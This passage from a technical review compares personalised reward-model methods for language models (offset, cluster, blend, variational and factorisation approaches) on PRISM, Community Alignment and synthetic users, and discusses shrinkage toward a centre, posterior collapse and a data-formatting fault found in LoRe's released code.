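Li and colleagues conclude that the cluster-based model performs best on PRISM. But the model with personal offsets beat ordinary DPO on two more samples than the 10-cluster model did, and on one fewer than the 100-cluster model did. With 76 samples, each win rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, so these differences are too small to show which form is better.

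The overall advantage over ordinary training is also less certain than it looks, because Li and colleagues counted a tie as a win for both sides. If a quarter of the samples were ties and the systems split the rest evenly, each would score 62.5 per cent. The results also depend heavily on the choice of test users. A version with 10 clusters and no text about the user won 51.3 per cent of the same 76 samples against ordinary DPO, but 65.4 per cent of 256 conversation turns from 70 users.

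Only ten of the 20 test users in the main comparison had appeared in the training data. The other ten received the generic embedding, so personal offsets did not affect their results. A useful comparison would need more users from the training data and their own judgements of the responses.

### Whether a centre treats people as deviations from a norm

Chen and colleagues, who developed PAL, object to the offset form in principle. In their preprint, they argue that people's preferences are "not just noisy perturbations of a universal model" and can differ in systematic ways. They criticise personalized RLHF for treating each individual as a perturbation of a general embedding, and call this formulation "still homogeneous". In the conference version, they apply that last criticism only to people outside the training data, for whom personalized RLHF uses only the generic embedding.

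A defender of offsets could reply that a perturbation doesn't have to be small or random. An offset of −1.6 on detail describes someone who disagrees with the average person about detail, and repeated choices can show that this preference is lasting. Without a penalty on the offset, w̄ + δ_u can represent any set of weights, wherever the centre is, whereas blends can only represent weights inside the convex hull of their prototypes.

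The poor results for new users also don't show which representation is better. A developer could freeze the language model and fit a new person's offset to ten choices, as Chen and colleagues fitted PAL's blend weights. PAL also defaults to a shared centre for someone who has made no choices.

The objection is stronger against the penalty. A mixed-effects model requires more evidence to describe someone as unusual than as typical, and the majority largely determines what counts as typical. The developer can change this by choosing a different centre. If the three groups in the example counted equally, the centre on detail would be 0, and a dissenter's estimate would have the right sign from the first reading. But predictions for newcomers from the majority would be less accurate. Before they had made any choices, the model would put their chance of choosing the more detailed of two responses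 at 50 per cent, compared with 65 per cent under the ordinary average and a true figure of 73 per cent.

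## Reward models with continuous hidden traits

Variational preference learning, a method by Poddar and colleagues, gives each person a hidden vector z. It has no prototypes and no stated centre from which to measure offsets. Psychologists also place people on unobserved traits, but they usually link a trait to each answer with a simple formula rather than a neural network.

### From choices to a hidden vector

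One neural network, the encoder, infers z from a person's choices, and another, the decoder, uses z to score responses. They train together:

1. Pick a person and take a few of their comparisons as context. The main language experiments used up to eight.
2. Use a language model to turn each response, along with its prompt, into an embedding. The encoder combines the two embeddings in each comparison and then pools the comparisons, learning how much each should count.
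3. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each entry of z. A large s means that the choices leave that entry uncertain.
4. Draw a z at random from this bell-shaped distribution.
5. The decoder uses z to score the two responses in another of the person's comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into a probability.
6. Adjust both networks to improve the objective below, then repeat with another person.

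For a new user, the developer only has to run the encoder on a few of that user's choices, with no further training.

### How the prior brings back a centre

Training maximises

E[log P(choice given z)] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

where q is the encoder's distribution for this person and p is the prior, a distribution fixed before seeing any choices. The first term is the average log-probability of the person's actual choices over draws of z, so it rewards accurate predictions. The second is the KL divergence between q and p, multiplied by a strength β that the developer sets. It penalises the encoder for moving a person away from the prior.

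The usual prior gives every entry of z a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For one entry, the divergence is then

KL = ½ (μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

This is zero for μ = 0 and s = 1, and about 2.3 for μ = 2 and s = 0.5. The μ² term is the same squared penalty that offset models use, so the prior reintroduces a centre at zero. If z were a single number that we could measure directly n times with noise variance λ, the best estimate would be n/(n + βλ) times the average measurement. This factor again shrinks the estimate toward zero, and someone who has made no choices stays at zero.

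Zero will often correspond to the majority. It doesn't have to correspond to the population's average weights, because the decoder can stretch and bend the space. Suppose z is a single number and the decoder gives each of the three groups in the example of 100 people its own interval on the line, holding 70, 20 and 10 per cent of the prior. The majority's interval must include zero, whatever the order of the groups, because only half of the prior lies on either side of zero. A developer who sets z to 0 for newcomers therefore treats them all as members of the majority.

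Poddar and colleagues let training move the prior's centre in their robot simulations. In their language experiments, they set β to 0.0001 for a simple dataset about pets and to 0 for a harder one, so the harder test had no pull toward a centre.

### Groups with conflicting preferences

The pets dataset contains sentences about birds, dogs, cats and rabbits. Two simulated groups of users both like birds best and rabbits least, but they disagree on whether dogs or cats come second. The harder dataset comes from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored responses on several qualities. Each simulated user cares about only one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, and Poddar and colleagues removed the pairs on which all types of user agreed. The table shows the percentage of choices that reward models based on GPT-2, a small language model, predicted correctly.

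| Test | Single reward model | Variational preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Pets, all pairs | 94.9 | 100 |
| Pets, dogs against cats | 63.3 | 100 |
| UltraFeedback, two types of user | 49.8 | 74.8 |
| UltraFeedback, four types of user | 53.5 | 61.5 |

The first two rows show that overall accuracy can hide a conflict between groups. The single reward model was nearly perfect across all pairs but did much worse on the only question that divided the groups. The pets test was easy for the encoder because every context comparison was between a dog and a cat, so one answer was enough to identify a person's group.

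In one of the robot simulations, five users ranked five places in a home where a robot could put a bowl. Most ranked the desk first, and a single reward model learned that preference for everyone. Variational preference learning recovered all five users' rankings. This kind of model can therefore represent a small group's preferences if the encoder can distinguish the group's members from other users and the decoder uses the difference.

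The method still beat a single reward model on UltraFeedback when the researchers reversed a quarter of the context choices. When they reversed half, the context carried no information about the person and the advantage disappeared.

### When the model ignores the hidden vector

The decoder can also learn to predict without using z. The encoder can then reduce its penalty to zero by giving everybody the same distribution, μ = 0 and s = 1, without making any prediction worse. This is called posterior collapse, and it leaves the developer with a single reward model for everyone, even though they trained a personalised one.

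*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports this in variational preference learning. With four types of user, no entry of z varied noticeably from one user to another, at any of three settings of β and with either of two Llama 3 models. Accuracy was about 57 per cent, the same as for a single reward model. On the pets dataset, the larger model's accuracy was 75.3 per cent, compared with 99.7 for the smaller one.

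Kim and Kim attribute the collapse to noisy feedback, the difficulty of compressing it into one vector, and a decoder that can predict choices fairly well from the text alone. The penalty can't be the whole explanation, because with two types of user the vector collapsed at the weakest setting of β but not at the middle one. Even at the middle setting, where about 90 per cent of the vector's entries varied, accuracy was no more than 0.1 points above that of a single reward model. A hidden vector can therefore differ between people without improving predictions.

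To fix this, they pair each person with an imaginary user who makes the opposite choice every time, and they penalise the encoder unless the two users' means point in opposite directions. This penalises an encoder that gives everyone the same vector. With further changes to the encoder and decoder, accuracy on four types rose to about 62 per cent, and around 75 to 95 per cent of the entries varied.

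The mirroring also changes what the centre means. Reversing an empty list of choices leaves it empty, so a new user's mean must equal its own opposite, which makes it zero. If the decoder also followed the rule exactly, it would give this user an even chance of choosing either response, and zero would represent indifference rather than the majority's taste.

*Latent Similarity Gaussian Processes* (2026), a study of suicide-risk forecasting, describes a related problem outside preference learning, a "personalization collapse". It proves that a common simplification in fitting such models adds a penalty that vanishes only when one model serves everyone.

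Accuracy on real people's choices has been modest. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports that variational preference learning predicted 59.2 per cent of PRISM choices, compared with 60.1 for a single reward model. It was also less accurate on the Reddit summaries and on PersonalLLM's artificial users. Collapse alone should have made the two methods equally accurate, so the training of variational preference learning probably had other problems.

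In *VISTA*, Xu, Adams and colleagues (2026) obtained better results from survey answers. They trained a similar encoder, with the mirroring remedy, on British and American responses to the World Values Survey, which covers subjects such as religion and politics. To check that the model was using z, they gave each person somebody else's vector. The model predicted people's remaining answers 8.7 percentage points more accurately with their own vectors than with somebody else's. The gain for PAL was 6.6 points. Each respondent had supplied about 130 answers, far more than most chatbot users would.

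### What one principal component leaves out

Other continuous models return to user weights, which are easier to inspect than a neural network's use of z. They keep the number of weights small by describing everyone along a few directions. Principal component analysis is the standard way to choose these directions. It finds the direction through the mean along which people vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and so on. Keeping the first few gives the smallest total squared error possible with that number of directions.

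In the example of 100 people, weights on detail have a variance of 0.44 and weights on warmth 0.16, with a covariance of −0.12. The first component points along (0.94, −0.35), toward more detail and less warmth. It accounts for 0.484 of the total variance of 0.60, or 81 per cent. If we discard the second component, each group moves to the nearest point on the line through the mean in that direction.

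| Group | True weights | First component around the mean | First component around zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 in the majority | (1, 0) | (1.02, 0.05) | (1, 0) |
| 20 warmth-lovers | (0, 1) | (−0.19, 0.49) | (0, 0) |
| 10 dissenters | (−1, 0) | (−0.74, 0.70) | (−1, 0) |

The approximation around the mean barely changes the majority's preferences. It halves the warmth-lovers' taste for warmth and gives them a slight dislike of detail. The dissenters now appear to want warmth almost as strongly as they dislike detail, so the model gives them only a 51 per cent chance of choosing the less detailed response C over the warmer response B, when the true figure is 73 per cent. The approximation discards 19 per cent of the variance, and nearly 99 per cent of the resulting error falls on the 30 people outside the majority.

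The last column shows the result without a centre, where the best single direction is detail itself. A negative weight on detail describes the dissenters perfectly, but the model represents the warmth-lovers as indifferent to everything. The point the developer measures from, as well as group size, therefore affects which minority the model still represents after truncation.

With a single dissenter instead of ten, the first component around the mean accounts for 94 per cent of the variance and puts that person at about (−0.10, 1.00). More generally, suppose 1 per cent of people have a weight of 3 on some feature and everyone else has a weight of 0. The variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 3², or about 0.09. If half the population has a weight of 0.5 on another feature and the other half has −0.5, that feature's variance is 0.25. When the two features are unrelated and only one component can be kept,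 principal component analysis keeps the mild disagreement and discards the strong minority taste.

### Components of responses

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) apply the method to comparisons rather than to people. For each of about 550,000 comparisons, they subtract the rejected response's embedding from the chosen one's. They use each principal component of these differences as a reward function and call the resulting set Decomposed Reward Models. An embedding with 2,048 entries gives 2,048 components, of which they use the 100 with the most variance.

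People's choices have little influence on these components. Reversing a choice changes the difference z to −z, but the analysis uses products of pairs of entries in z, which stay the same when both signs flip. Choices affect the components only through the average difference, which the method subtracts first. The leading components therefore describe how the responses differ more than what people disagree about.

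The majority can't outvote a small group when the method selects components, because a dissenter's comparison counts the same as anyone else's. But if responses rarely differ in warmth, the direction for warmth may fall outside the first 100 components even if many people care about it. Luo and colleagues leave open whether the last components capture noise or meaningful subtleties.

To adapt to a user, the method calculates each component's average Bradley–Terry loss L_k on a few of that user's choices, and sets

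weight on component k = exp(−L_k) / Σ_j exp(−L_j)

These weights are always positive. Suppose the components are detail and warmth, and a dissenter is shown pairs of equally warm responses that differ by one unit of detail and always chooses the less detailed one. The losses are 1.31 for detail and 0.69 for warmth, which give weights of 0.35 and 0.65, so the model predicts that the dissenter prefers more detail.

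Luo and colleagues point out that a component's sign is arbitrary and that we need to consider both directions. If we add the reversed copy of each component, the dissenter's net weights become −0.23 on detail and 0 on warmth. The sign is now right, but the preference is less than a quarter of its true strength. More choices of the same kind wouldn't strengthen it, because the formula uses the average loss.

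In tests on five qualities, including humour and scientific rigour, five examples of each raised a small reward model's overall accuracy from 71.4 to 90.0 per cent. Much of this gain came from having many directions to choose from, as 100 random directions reached 84.8 per cent. With a larger model, the best random set reached 87.5 per cent and principal components reached 93.1. Each test "user" was one of these qualities, so the results don't show how well the method would represent a person with several tastes.

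### Signed weights from about ten answers

PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization) learns its reward functions from differences between people. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) arrange the training data in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. They first estimate the users' weights and the shared reward functions with a matrix factorisation closely related to principal component analysis, then train both to fit the users' choices under the Bradley–Terry model.

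The weights can be positive or negative, so one function for detail can serve people who want more of it and people who want less. PReF also penalises the squared length of each person's weight vector, which shrinks estimates toward zero rather than toward the average person. As with the offset models, shrinking toward zero helps people who disagree with the majority but makes first guesses less accurate for newcomers who agree with it.

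The model can still miss a small group if it has too few functions, as happened with the warmth-lovers in the last column of the table. Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six functions when each user supplied 40 answers, and suggest choosing the number by looking for an elbow in the factorisation. As in archetypal analysis, this method can miss a small group. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) states the underlying requirement that the training population must reveal the shared directions that matter for individual recommendations.

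PReF reduces the number of questions by choosing pairs for which its prediction is most uncertain, given the answers so far. Fifteen chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. In one experiment, language models simulated 84 users, each with two traits from a list of opposites such as wordy and concise. The table shows how often responses tailored to these users beat the original model's responses.

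| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| Variational preference learning | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The opposite traits may have given signed weights an advantage over PAL's blends. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested PReF with 28 volunteers, learning each person's weights from 15 choices. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's usual one 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 57.4 to 76.6. The volunteers didn't see responses tailored to somebody else, so part of the gain could come from tastes most of them shared.

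### Keeping track of uncertainty

PReF uses uncertainty to choose questions, but its reward for each person depends on a single best estimate of the weights. Variational Reward Factorization also uses uncertainty in its predictions. Its encoder turns each comparison into a bell-shaped estimate of the person's position and combines these estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. If one comparison gives an estimate of −1 with variance 1 and another gives 1 with variance 4, the combined estimate is −0.6 with variance 0.8.

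The method then compares this distribution with K learned types, each also a bell-shaped distribution, and gives the closest types the largest weights. Although the position is continuous, the final weights are those of an ordinary blend. They can't be negative, so the dissenters need a function that rewards less detail.

The prior is an equal mixture of the K types instead of one bell curve around zero, so a type that describes ten people counts as much as one that describes 70. When the researchers substituted a standard normal prior, accuracy fell from 95.3 to 91.7 per cent on PersonalLLM's most diverse users and from 61.8 to 60.2 per cent on PRISM.

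The training loss also makes predictions less confident when the types in a person's blend disagree. If μ_Δ is the average score difference across the types and v is its variance, both using the person's weights, the probability becomes

σ(μ_Δ / √(1 + πv/8))

Suppose someone is an even blend of two types, one that favours a response by 3 points and one that opposes it by 1. The average is 1, and the variance of 4 lowers the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.65. This is sensible if we don't know which type the person belongs to, but too close to 0.5 if the person is a settled blend. The discount could also disadvantage a small group that no type fits well. If its members receive widely spread weights, their choices influence training less, so training is less likely to create the type they need.

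*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* reports that its model's confidence on PRISM was off by an average of 2.7 percentage points, compared with 8.4 for a single reward model. On the larger set of Reddit summaries, its error was slightly higher than the single model's, at 12.2 points compared with 11.6. The single model doesn't personalise, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of tracking uncertainty from the benefit of personalisation.

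Developers can also use uncertainty to decide when to stop asking questions. Xu and colleagues choose the survey question they expect to reveal most about the remaining answers, and stop when the expected gain becomes small. On the World Values Survey, this method used 6 per cent of the questionnaire and kept 94 per cent of the improvement from using all of a person's answers. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) similarly starts from correlations in the population and updates them after every answer. Such methods save the most effort for people whose tastes go together in the usual way, but they may never ask someone with an unusual combination the question that would reveal it.

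*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) adds a safeguard by using a population model to choose questions only while that model predicts earlier users' choices better than a model that learns about each user separately. But the test covers earlier users as a whole, so the population model could pass it and still be misleading for a small group.

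## Where the descriptions coincide, and a direct comparison

A blend of extreme types and a deviation from a typical person can describe the same person and predict the same choices. The two forms differ in how they handle people whose tastes lie outside the types and people who have supplied little data, and in how well we can interpret their fitted numbers. Eldagla and colleagues tested both forms on the same choices, and their results suggest that preventing overfitting matters more than the choice of form.

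### Rewriting one form as the other

Suppose a person's weights are a blend of K types, and let t̄ be the plain average of the types, (t_1 + … + t_K) / K. Then

w_u = a_u1 t_1 + … + a_uK t_K = t̄ + (a_u1 − 1/K) t_1 + … + (a_uK − 1/K) t_K

The amounts subtracted inside the brackets add up to t̄, which the first term adds back. Everything after t̄ is a personal offset. Any other blend of the types can serve as the centre. If we replace each 1/K with the population's average share of that type, the centre becomes the population mean.

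In the example of 100 people, the types (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0) have a plain average of (0, 0.33), and a dissenter's offset from it is (−1, −0.33). Weighting the types by their average shares in the population, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, moves the centre to (0.6, 0.2) and changes the dissenter's offset to (−1.6, −0.2). In both cases the centre plus the offset is (−1, 0), so the predictions are the same.

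An offset can be converted to a blend only if the person lies inside the types' convex hull. Moving the types outwards enlarges the hull, but two types still enclose at most a line segment, and three at most a triangle. Signed weights on K shared functions can vary in K independent directions, so a blend needs K + 1 types to cover the same population.

The simplest case has a single function v, which a person can weight positively or negatively. A blend of v and its reverse gives

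a · v + (1 − a) · (−v) = (2a − 1) · v

This blend runs from −v when a is 0 to v when a is 1. To cover people with weights as large as 3, the analyst can blend 3v and −3v instead. Eldagla and colleagues use this argument to explain why one function with signed weights can replace two with non-negative weights. If a simplex model has only one function, everyone's weight on it must be 1, so a rank-one LoRe model is an ordinary single reward model.

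### Outside the types, and before any data

As the dissenters have shown, a blend model can only estimate someone's preferences as a mix of its types, however many choices it is given. A centre-plus-offset model with the same features gets closer to the person's true weights with each informative choice.

The two forms also treat people with no data differently. An offset model places them at the centre, while a blend model needs an extra rule to set their shares. If the rule assigns average shares, as in PAL, they start at the population mean, as in an offset model. Equal shares of the three types would instead start them at (0, 0.33), with no preference about detail.

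A third difference is in how the two approaches treat unusual people. A squared penalty on offsets from the mean is 13 times as large for a dissenter as for a majority member, because their squared offsets are 2.6 and 0.2. The simplex adds no such penalty. If one of the types is at (−1, 0), a blend model can place a dissenter there as easily as it places a majority member at (1, 0). LoRe's code includes an optional penalty, but it applies to the shared functions instead of to people. It pulls the functions toward the pretrained reward model's scores, which makes the types more alike.

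### Which parts of a fit the data determine

Suppose a model with signed weights has two shared functions, detail and warmth. We can replace the first with "detail plus warmth" and keep the second. A majority member's weights then change from (1, 0) to (1, −1), because

1 · (detail + warmth) − 1 · warmth = detail

Every response keeps its score, so the predictions don't change. But an analyst who took the new weights literally would conclude that this person dislikes warmth, when they are indifferent to it.

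The general argument takes one line. Write the K shared scores as a row φ and a person's weights as a column w_u, and choose any K × K matrix R that has an inverse. Then

(φR)(R⁻¹w_u) = φw_u

A rotation is one such matrix. The data can therefore determine each person's overall reward function, but not the separate functions the model combines to build it. Eldagla and colleagues note that the right choice of R could give a single function any degree of similarity to a concept such as helpfulness, so they interpret only the overall reward functions of the population and of each person, which R can't change. For analysts who need separate axes, they suggest taking the principal components of people's offsets, again measured as reward functions, and rotating those components to make them easier to interpret.

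The simplex rules out most choices of R, because everyone's new weights must still be non-negative and sum to one. Some remain, since types at −3 and 3 can fit the same people as types at −1 and 1. For the corners to be identifiable, people's choices must determine each person's reward function, and the types must be independent. If three types lay on one line, for example, the same person could have several different blends.

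The analyst also needs one of the rules described earlier to stop the types from moving further out. If at least one person must belong purely to each type, the types are the corners of the people's convex hull, and only their order is arbitrary.

Without pure examples, the analyst can look for the smallest region that encloses everyone, but this works only if some people are close to the corners, which represent the pure types. Suppose there are three types and, for every pair, some people are a 75–25 blend, whichever type is the larger share. The smallest triangle around these people is the true one. If the most extreme people are 60–40 blends instead, an upside-down triangle with 64 per cent of the area also encloses everyone, so the analyst would pick the wrong types. In this symmetrical arrangement, the method works only if the most extreme people are more than two thirds one type.

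### The design of Reward Basis Decomposition

Reward Basis Decomposition is Eldagla and colleagues' version of the centre-plus-offset form. Like LoRe, it starts from a response's embedding e, taken from a frozen, pretrained reward model. A learned matrix V turns the embedding into K shared scores, and person u's reward is

r_u = e · V(w̄ + δ_u)

The population's reward function is therefore Vw̄, and a person's departure from it is Vδ_u. Training minimises

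average Bradley–Terry loss + λ_pop ‖Vw̄‖² + λ_δ · (average of ‖Vδ_u‖² over people)

The penalties apply to the reward functions themselves, so replacing V with VR doesn't change them. The researchers chose the penalty strengths using separate validation data and ended training when the validation results stopped improving. Unlike LoRe, the method gives people influence in proportion to how many comparisons they supplied.

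The comparison used LoRe's released code, with two faults corrected, on the same embeddings and data splits. It included 200 annotators from the English part of Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each, and 1,029 people from PRISM, with a median of about 15. It also included synthetic users with known tastes.

### Synthetic users with opposed tastes

The synthetic population had 60 users, each of whom liked some of ten qualities and disliked others. A language model wrote 20 responses to each of 60 prompts, one strong and one weak in each quality. All users judged responses from this common pool. If each user had judged only responses written for them, a single reward function could have succeeded by detecting that a response matched its intended reader.

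Users disagreed about which response was better in 37 per cent of the distinct pairs. In one run, a single function for everyone predicted 52.2 per cent of choices on new prompts, while functions fitted to each user predicted 91.1 per cent.

At rank one, Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 89.0 per cent of choices, compared with 50.9 per cent for LoRe. At rank two, LoRe reached 88.8 per cent. The algebra for v and −v predicts this pattern. The results also suggest that most of these users' tastes lay close to a single line, with people at both ends, since one function could not otherwise have predicted so many of their choices. The experiment is therefore a better test of how the methods handle opposed tastes than of how they handle many different kinds of taste.

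The model could predict well without identifying people correctly. The researchers checked whether each user's fitted reward function was closer to that user's true function than to anyone else's. Reward Basis Decomposition beat LoRe by 16 percentage points on average, but still matched about half of the users to someone else.

### Real choices in Community Alignment

The next table gives approximate accuracy on Community Alignment. The fitted models' figures cover several ranks.

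| Model | Training pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | not trained on these pairs | 64% |
| LoRe | 99.5% | 61% |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | 72.5% | 67% |

At ranks of five and above, Reward Basis Decomposition beat the pretrained model by 3.0 percentage points, while LoRe fell 3.2 points below it. LoRe had almost memorised its training pairs.

The personal offsets didn't measurably contribute to this gain. When Eldagla and colleagues set every offset to zero, held-out accuracy changed by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across ranks and runs. Removing the penalty, which could have suppressed useful offsets, didn't help. Personal offsets also didn't help the 141 people with at least 200 pairs each, or the 37 with at least 250.

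A gain for very few people could still be hard to see in an average. If 2 per cent of people each gained 10 percentage points, overall accuracy would rise by only 0.2 points, about one standard deviation. At rank one, a negative total weight reverses all of a person's predicted preferences. This happened in 13 of 1,000 fits and didn't improve overall accuracy.

Offsets didn't help with new people either. The researchers fitted the shared functions to 140 annotators and then estimated only the offsets for the other 60.

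| Pairs from each new person | Population function alone | With a personal offset |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The pretrained model scored 63.8 per cent on the same people, so the population function was useful even for people it had not been fitted to. The loss after five pairs may only mean that the penalty was too weak for so little data, because stronger shrinkage would have kept the estimates closer to the centre. The lack of any gain after 50 pairs is harder to explain by a weak penalty.

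### The fault in LoRe's code

Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list, so the embedding model received the rejected response with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could identify the chosen response by the absence of these marks, in both the training and held-out data.

With this fault, held-out accuracy was about 98 per cent. Once both responses had the same format, it fell to about 59 per cent, no better than the pretrained model. The fault had also made all the shared functions converge on the direction that detected the punctuation, so the model's apparent types were copies of each other.

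The second fault was that the code represented LoRe's pretrained reference model with a column from one of the network's internal layers instead of the weights that produce its score. LoRe's optional penalty therefore pulled the shared functions toward a direction unrelated to reward.

According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that the formatting fault affected the published accuracies. Its exact effect is unclear. A single reward model could have used the punctuation just as well, yet the one Bose and colleagues trained scored only 62.5 per cent on PRISM. We can't take LoRe's published 71.0 per cent as evidence for blends, but we also can't assume that the fault inflated it as much as it inflated the result from the released code.

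### Regularization and representation

Eldagla and colleagues attribute the gap on Community Alignment to regularization, meaning measures that prevent overfitting. The rank-one results support this. At that rank, LoRe has no personal component and scored 0.4 points below the pretrained model. Reward Basis Decomposition scored about 3 points above the pretrained model, and its personal terms made no difference. So more than half of the 6.2-point gap existed when both models effectively used one reward function for everybody. The rest appeared when LoRe gained more functions and began to memorise its training data.

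The accuracy of a single reward function also depended heavily on how the researchers fitted it. On PRISM, a plain logistic fit to the training pairs predicted 57.6 per cent of held-out choices, less than the pretrained model's 59.0 per cent. The population function from Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 63.3 per cent. A personalised model can easily appear to help just because researchers compare it with a poorly regularised single model.

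The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the simplex, because the two methods also differed in their penalties, training procedures and how they weighted people. The researchers ran LoRe without its optional penalty, as in the published objective, and describe this as the setting most favourable to LoRe. But a strong pull toward the pretrained model should have brought LoRe's accuracy back to about 64 per cent. A fairer test would give simplex weights and signed offsets the same penalties and stopping rule.

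Signed weights had a clear advantage only on the synthetic data at rank one, and LoRe caught up when given a second function. The real data had no personal differences that either form could use to improve its predictions.

### A centre that depends on the dataset

The population function accounts for all the gain, so it matters what that function represents. Eldagla and colleagues measured its similarity to eleven concepts, each defined by pairs of texts that a language model wrote to differ on that concept. The function was more similar to seven of them, including confidence, helpfulness and fluency, than a random direction would be. But the measurements depended on which language model wrote the texts. For repetition, texts from two models gave directions that pointed opposite ways.

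The numbers that make up the population function also varied between fits. When the researchers split 941 annotators into two halves and fitted each half separately, the two functions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 means the same direction. Yet their scores for held-out pairs correlated at 0.92, and both predicted the choices of one half about equally well. Many different directions in an embedding can rank the available responses in nearly the same order, so interpreting the direction is riskier than using its predictions.

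The function didn't transfer well between datasets. On Community Alignment, the version fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8 per cent of choices, compared with 63.6 per cent for the pretrained model and 70.5 per cent for the version fitted to Community Alignment itself. A shared centre therefore describes a particular group of people answering particular prompts, and a developer who reuses it elsewhere may get worse predictions than the unadjusted pretrained model would give.

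### A preference planted in PRISM

PRISM has so few pairs per person that even a sound method might miss real differences. To check this, Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to PRISM's embeddings. They picked a direction and replaced the existing difference between the two responses along it with a new difference that favoured one end for half the users and the other end for the rest. The new difference was half as long as a typical difference between two responses.

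With 15 pairs per person, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent, and the model assigned 99 per cent of people to the correct end. Fifteen pairs are therefore enough to detect a strong division between two groups.

The planted signal was far stronger than most real tastes would be. If the difference between two responses were spread evenly over all 4,096 entries of the embedding, each entry would carry 1/64 of the difference's total length, and the planted difference would be 32 times as large as the difference in a typical entry. The researchers tried only this strength and one eight times greater, and they don't claim to have ruled out weaker preferences.

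They also added the signal after the text had become an embedding, so the test can't show whether the embedding preserves the qualities that people disagree about. The pretrained reward model had learned to score responses for people in general, so it may discard distinctions that matter only to some. All the results come from this one model's embeddings, and repeating the test with several other models would be valuable.

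### Other tests on PRISM

Other researchers have found small or no gains from personalization on PRISM. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, tested several methods on embeddings from the same family of pretrained reward models. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* retrained a much smaller language model. The table shows the percentage of choices each method predicted correctly.

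| Method | Cai and colleagues | *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization* |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 64.4 | 60.1 |
| PAL | 61.5 | 60.8 |
| LoRe | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| Variational preference learning | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| The study's own method | 65.3 | 61.8 |

Cai and colleagues found that none of the existing personalised methods beat the single reward model on PRISM. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, gives each person weights on two shared functions. Everyone starts from the same learned weights, and the method takes one small step from there toward the person's own choices. The starting weights act as a centre, and the single step limits how far anyone's weights can move from it. When the researchers instead trained each person's weights independently, accuracy fell by nearly two points.

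The method's advantage is smaller than it looks in the table, because its best result used newer embeddings than the single reward model did. With the older embeddings, it scored 64.9 per cent, half a percentage point above the single model.

Cai and colleagues also give extra weight during training to people whose choices the model predicts badly. This raised overall accuracy from 64.5 to 64.9 per cent among new users, and accuracy for the worst-predicted tenth from 37.2 to 37.9 per cent. This group's score could fall below 50 per cent by chance, even if the model doesn't have their tastes backwards. If everyone had ten test pairs and the model had a 65 per cent chance of predicting each one correctly, the unluckiest tenth would average about 37 per cent. To find a badly served minority, researchers would need to use one set of choices to identify its members and another to test the model.

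Variational Reward Factorization beats the single model by a larger margin, 1.7 points, but part of that margin may come from the cautious training loss described earlier. With an ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, the same personalised model scored 58.2 per cent, below the single model. The full method's lead over PAL, the best of the other personalised methods, was largest when each new person had supplied only one comparison. The researchers take this as evidence that the method makes good use of scarce data, but it is also consistent with a model that had learned better shared functions and knew little about the individual.

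Results from language models acting as judges are similarly ambiguous. On the hard cases that Ryan and colleagues selected from PRISM, a judge with 70 billion parameters predicted 54.4 per cent of choices without personal information and 57.8 per cent after seeing examples of the person's earlier choices. Demographic details didn't help, as the judge scored 53.9 per cent with them. The examples may have taught the judge about the individual, or about what PRISM participants generally liked. Giving the judge somebody else's examples would help to separate these explanations.

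*P-GenRM* (2026) reports somewhat larger gains on the same benchmark, which combines PRISM with Chatbot Arena. Its personalised reward model, which also draws on similar users, beat the previous best method by an average of 2.77 per cent with an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.99 per cent with a 70-billion-parameter one. It also had the highest accuracy of the methods tested, at 65.2 per cent, when every group of similar people counted equally regardless of size. This measure is a better check on minority tastes than ordinary accuracy, but it could still miss a small group with unusual preferences if that group were counted as part of a larger one.

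Some other favourable results on PRISM rely partly on judgements made by AI. Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to add 50 users' preferences for each prompt, and Li and colleagues used an AI judge to obtain their win rates above 60 per cent. Neither result establishes that the participants' own choices contain enough personal information to improve predictions.

Personal terms do help predict ratings, as opposed to choices. The rating-scale corrections in *PEBS* reduced rating errors on PRISM but, as expected, left the accuracy of predicted choices unchanged at 68.34 per cent. Part of the improvement remained even when the researcher shuffled the reward model's scores, because a person's usual rating helps predict their other ratings even without any information about the response.

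Eldagla and colleagues' experiments appear to be the only evidence on Community Alignment. The dataset should have been more favourable to personalization than PRISM, because Zhang and colleagues designed its responses to differ in values and collected more choices from each person. But restricting the test to English excluded most of the data and probably many of the differences between countries.

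Personal differences were easier to detect in direct questions about values. In the World Values Survey test described earlier, for example, people's own hidden vectors predicted their answers better than somebody else's did. Eldagla and colleagues made the same kind of comparison on PRISM and Community Alignment and found a difference of approximately zero.

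## Whether people fall into types

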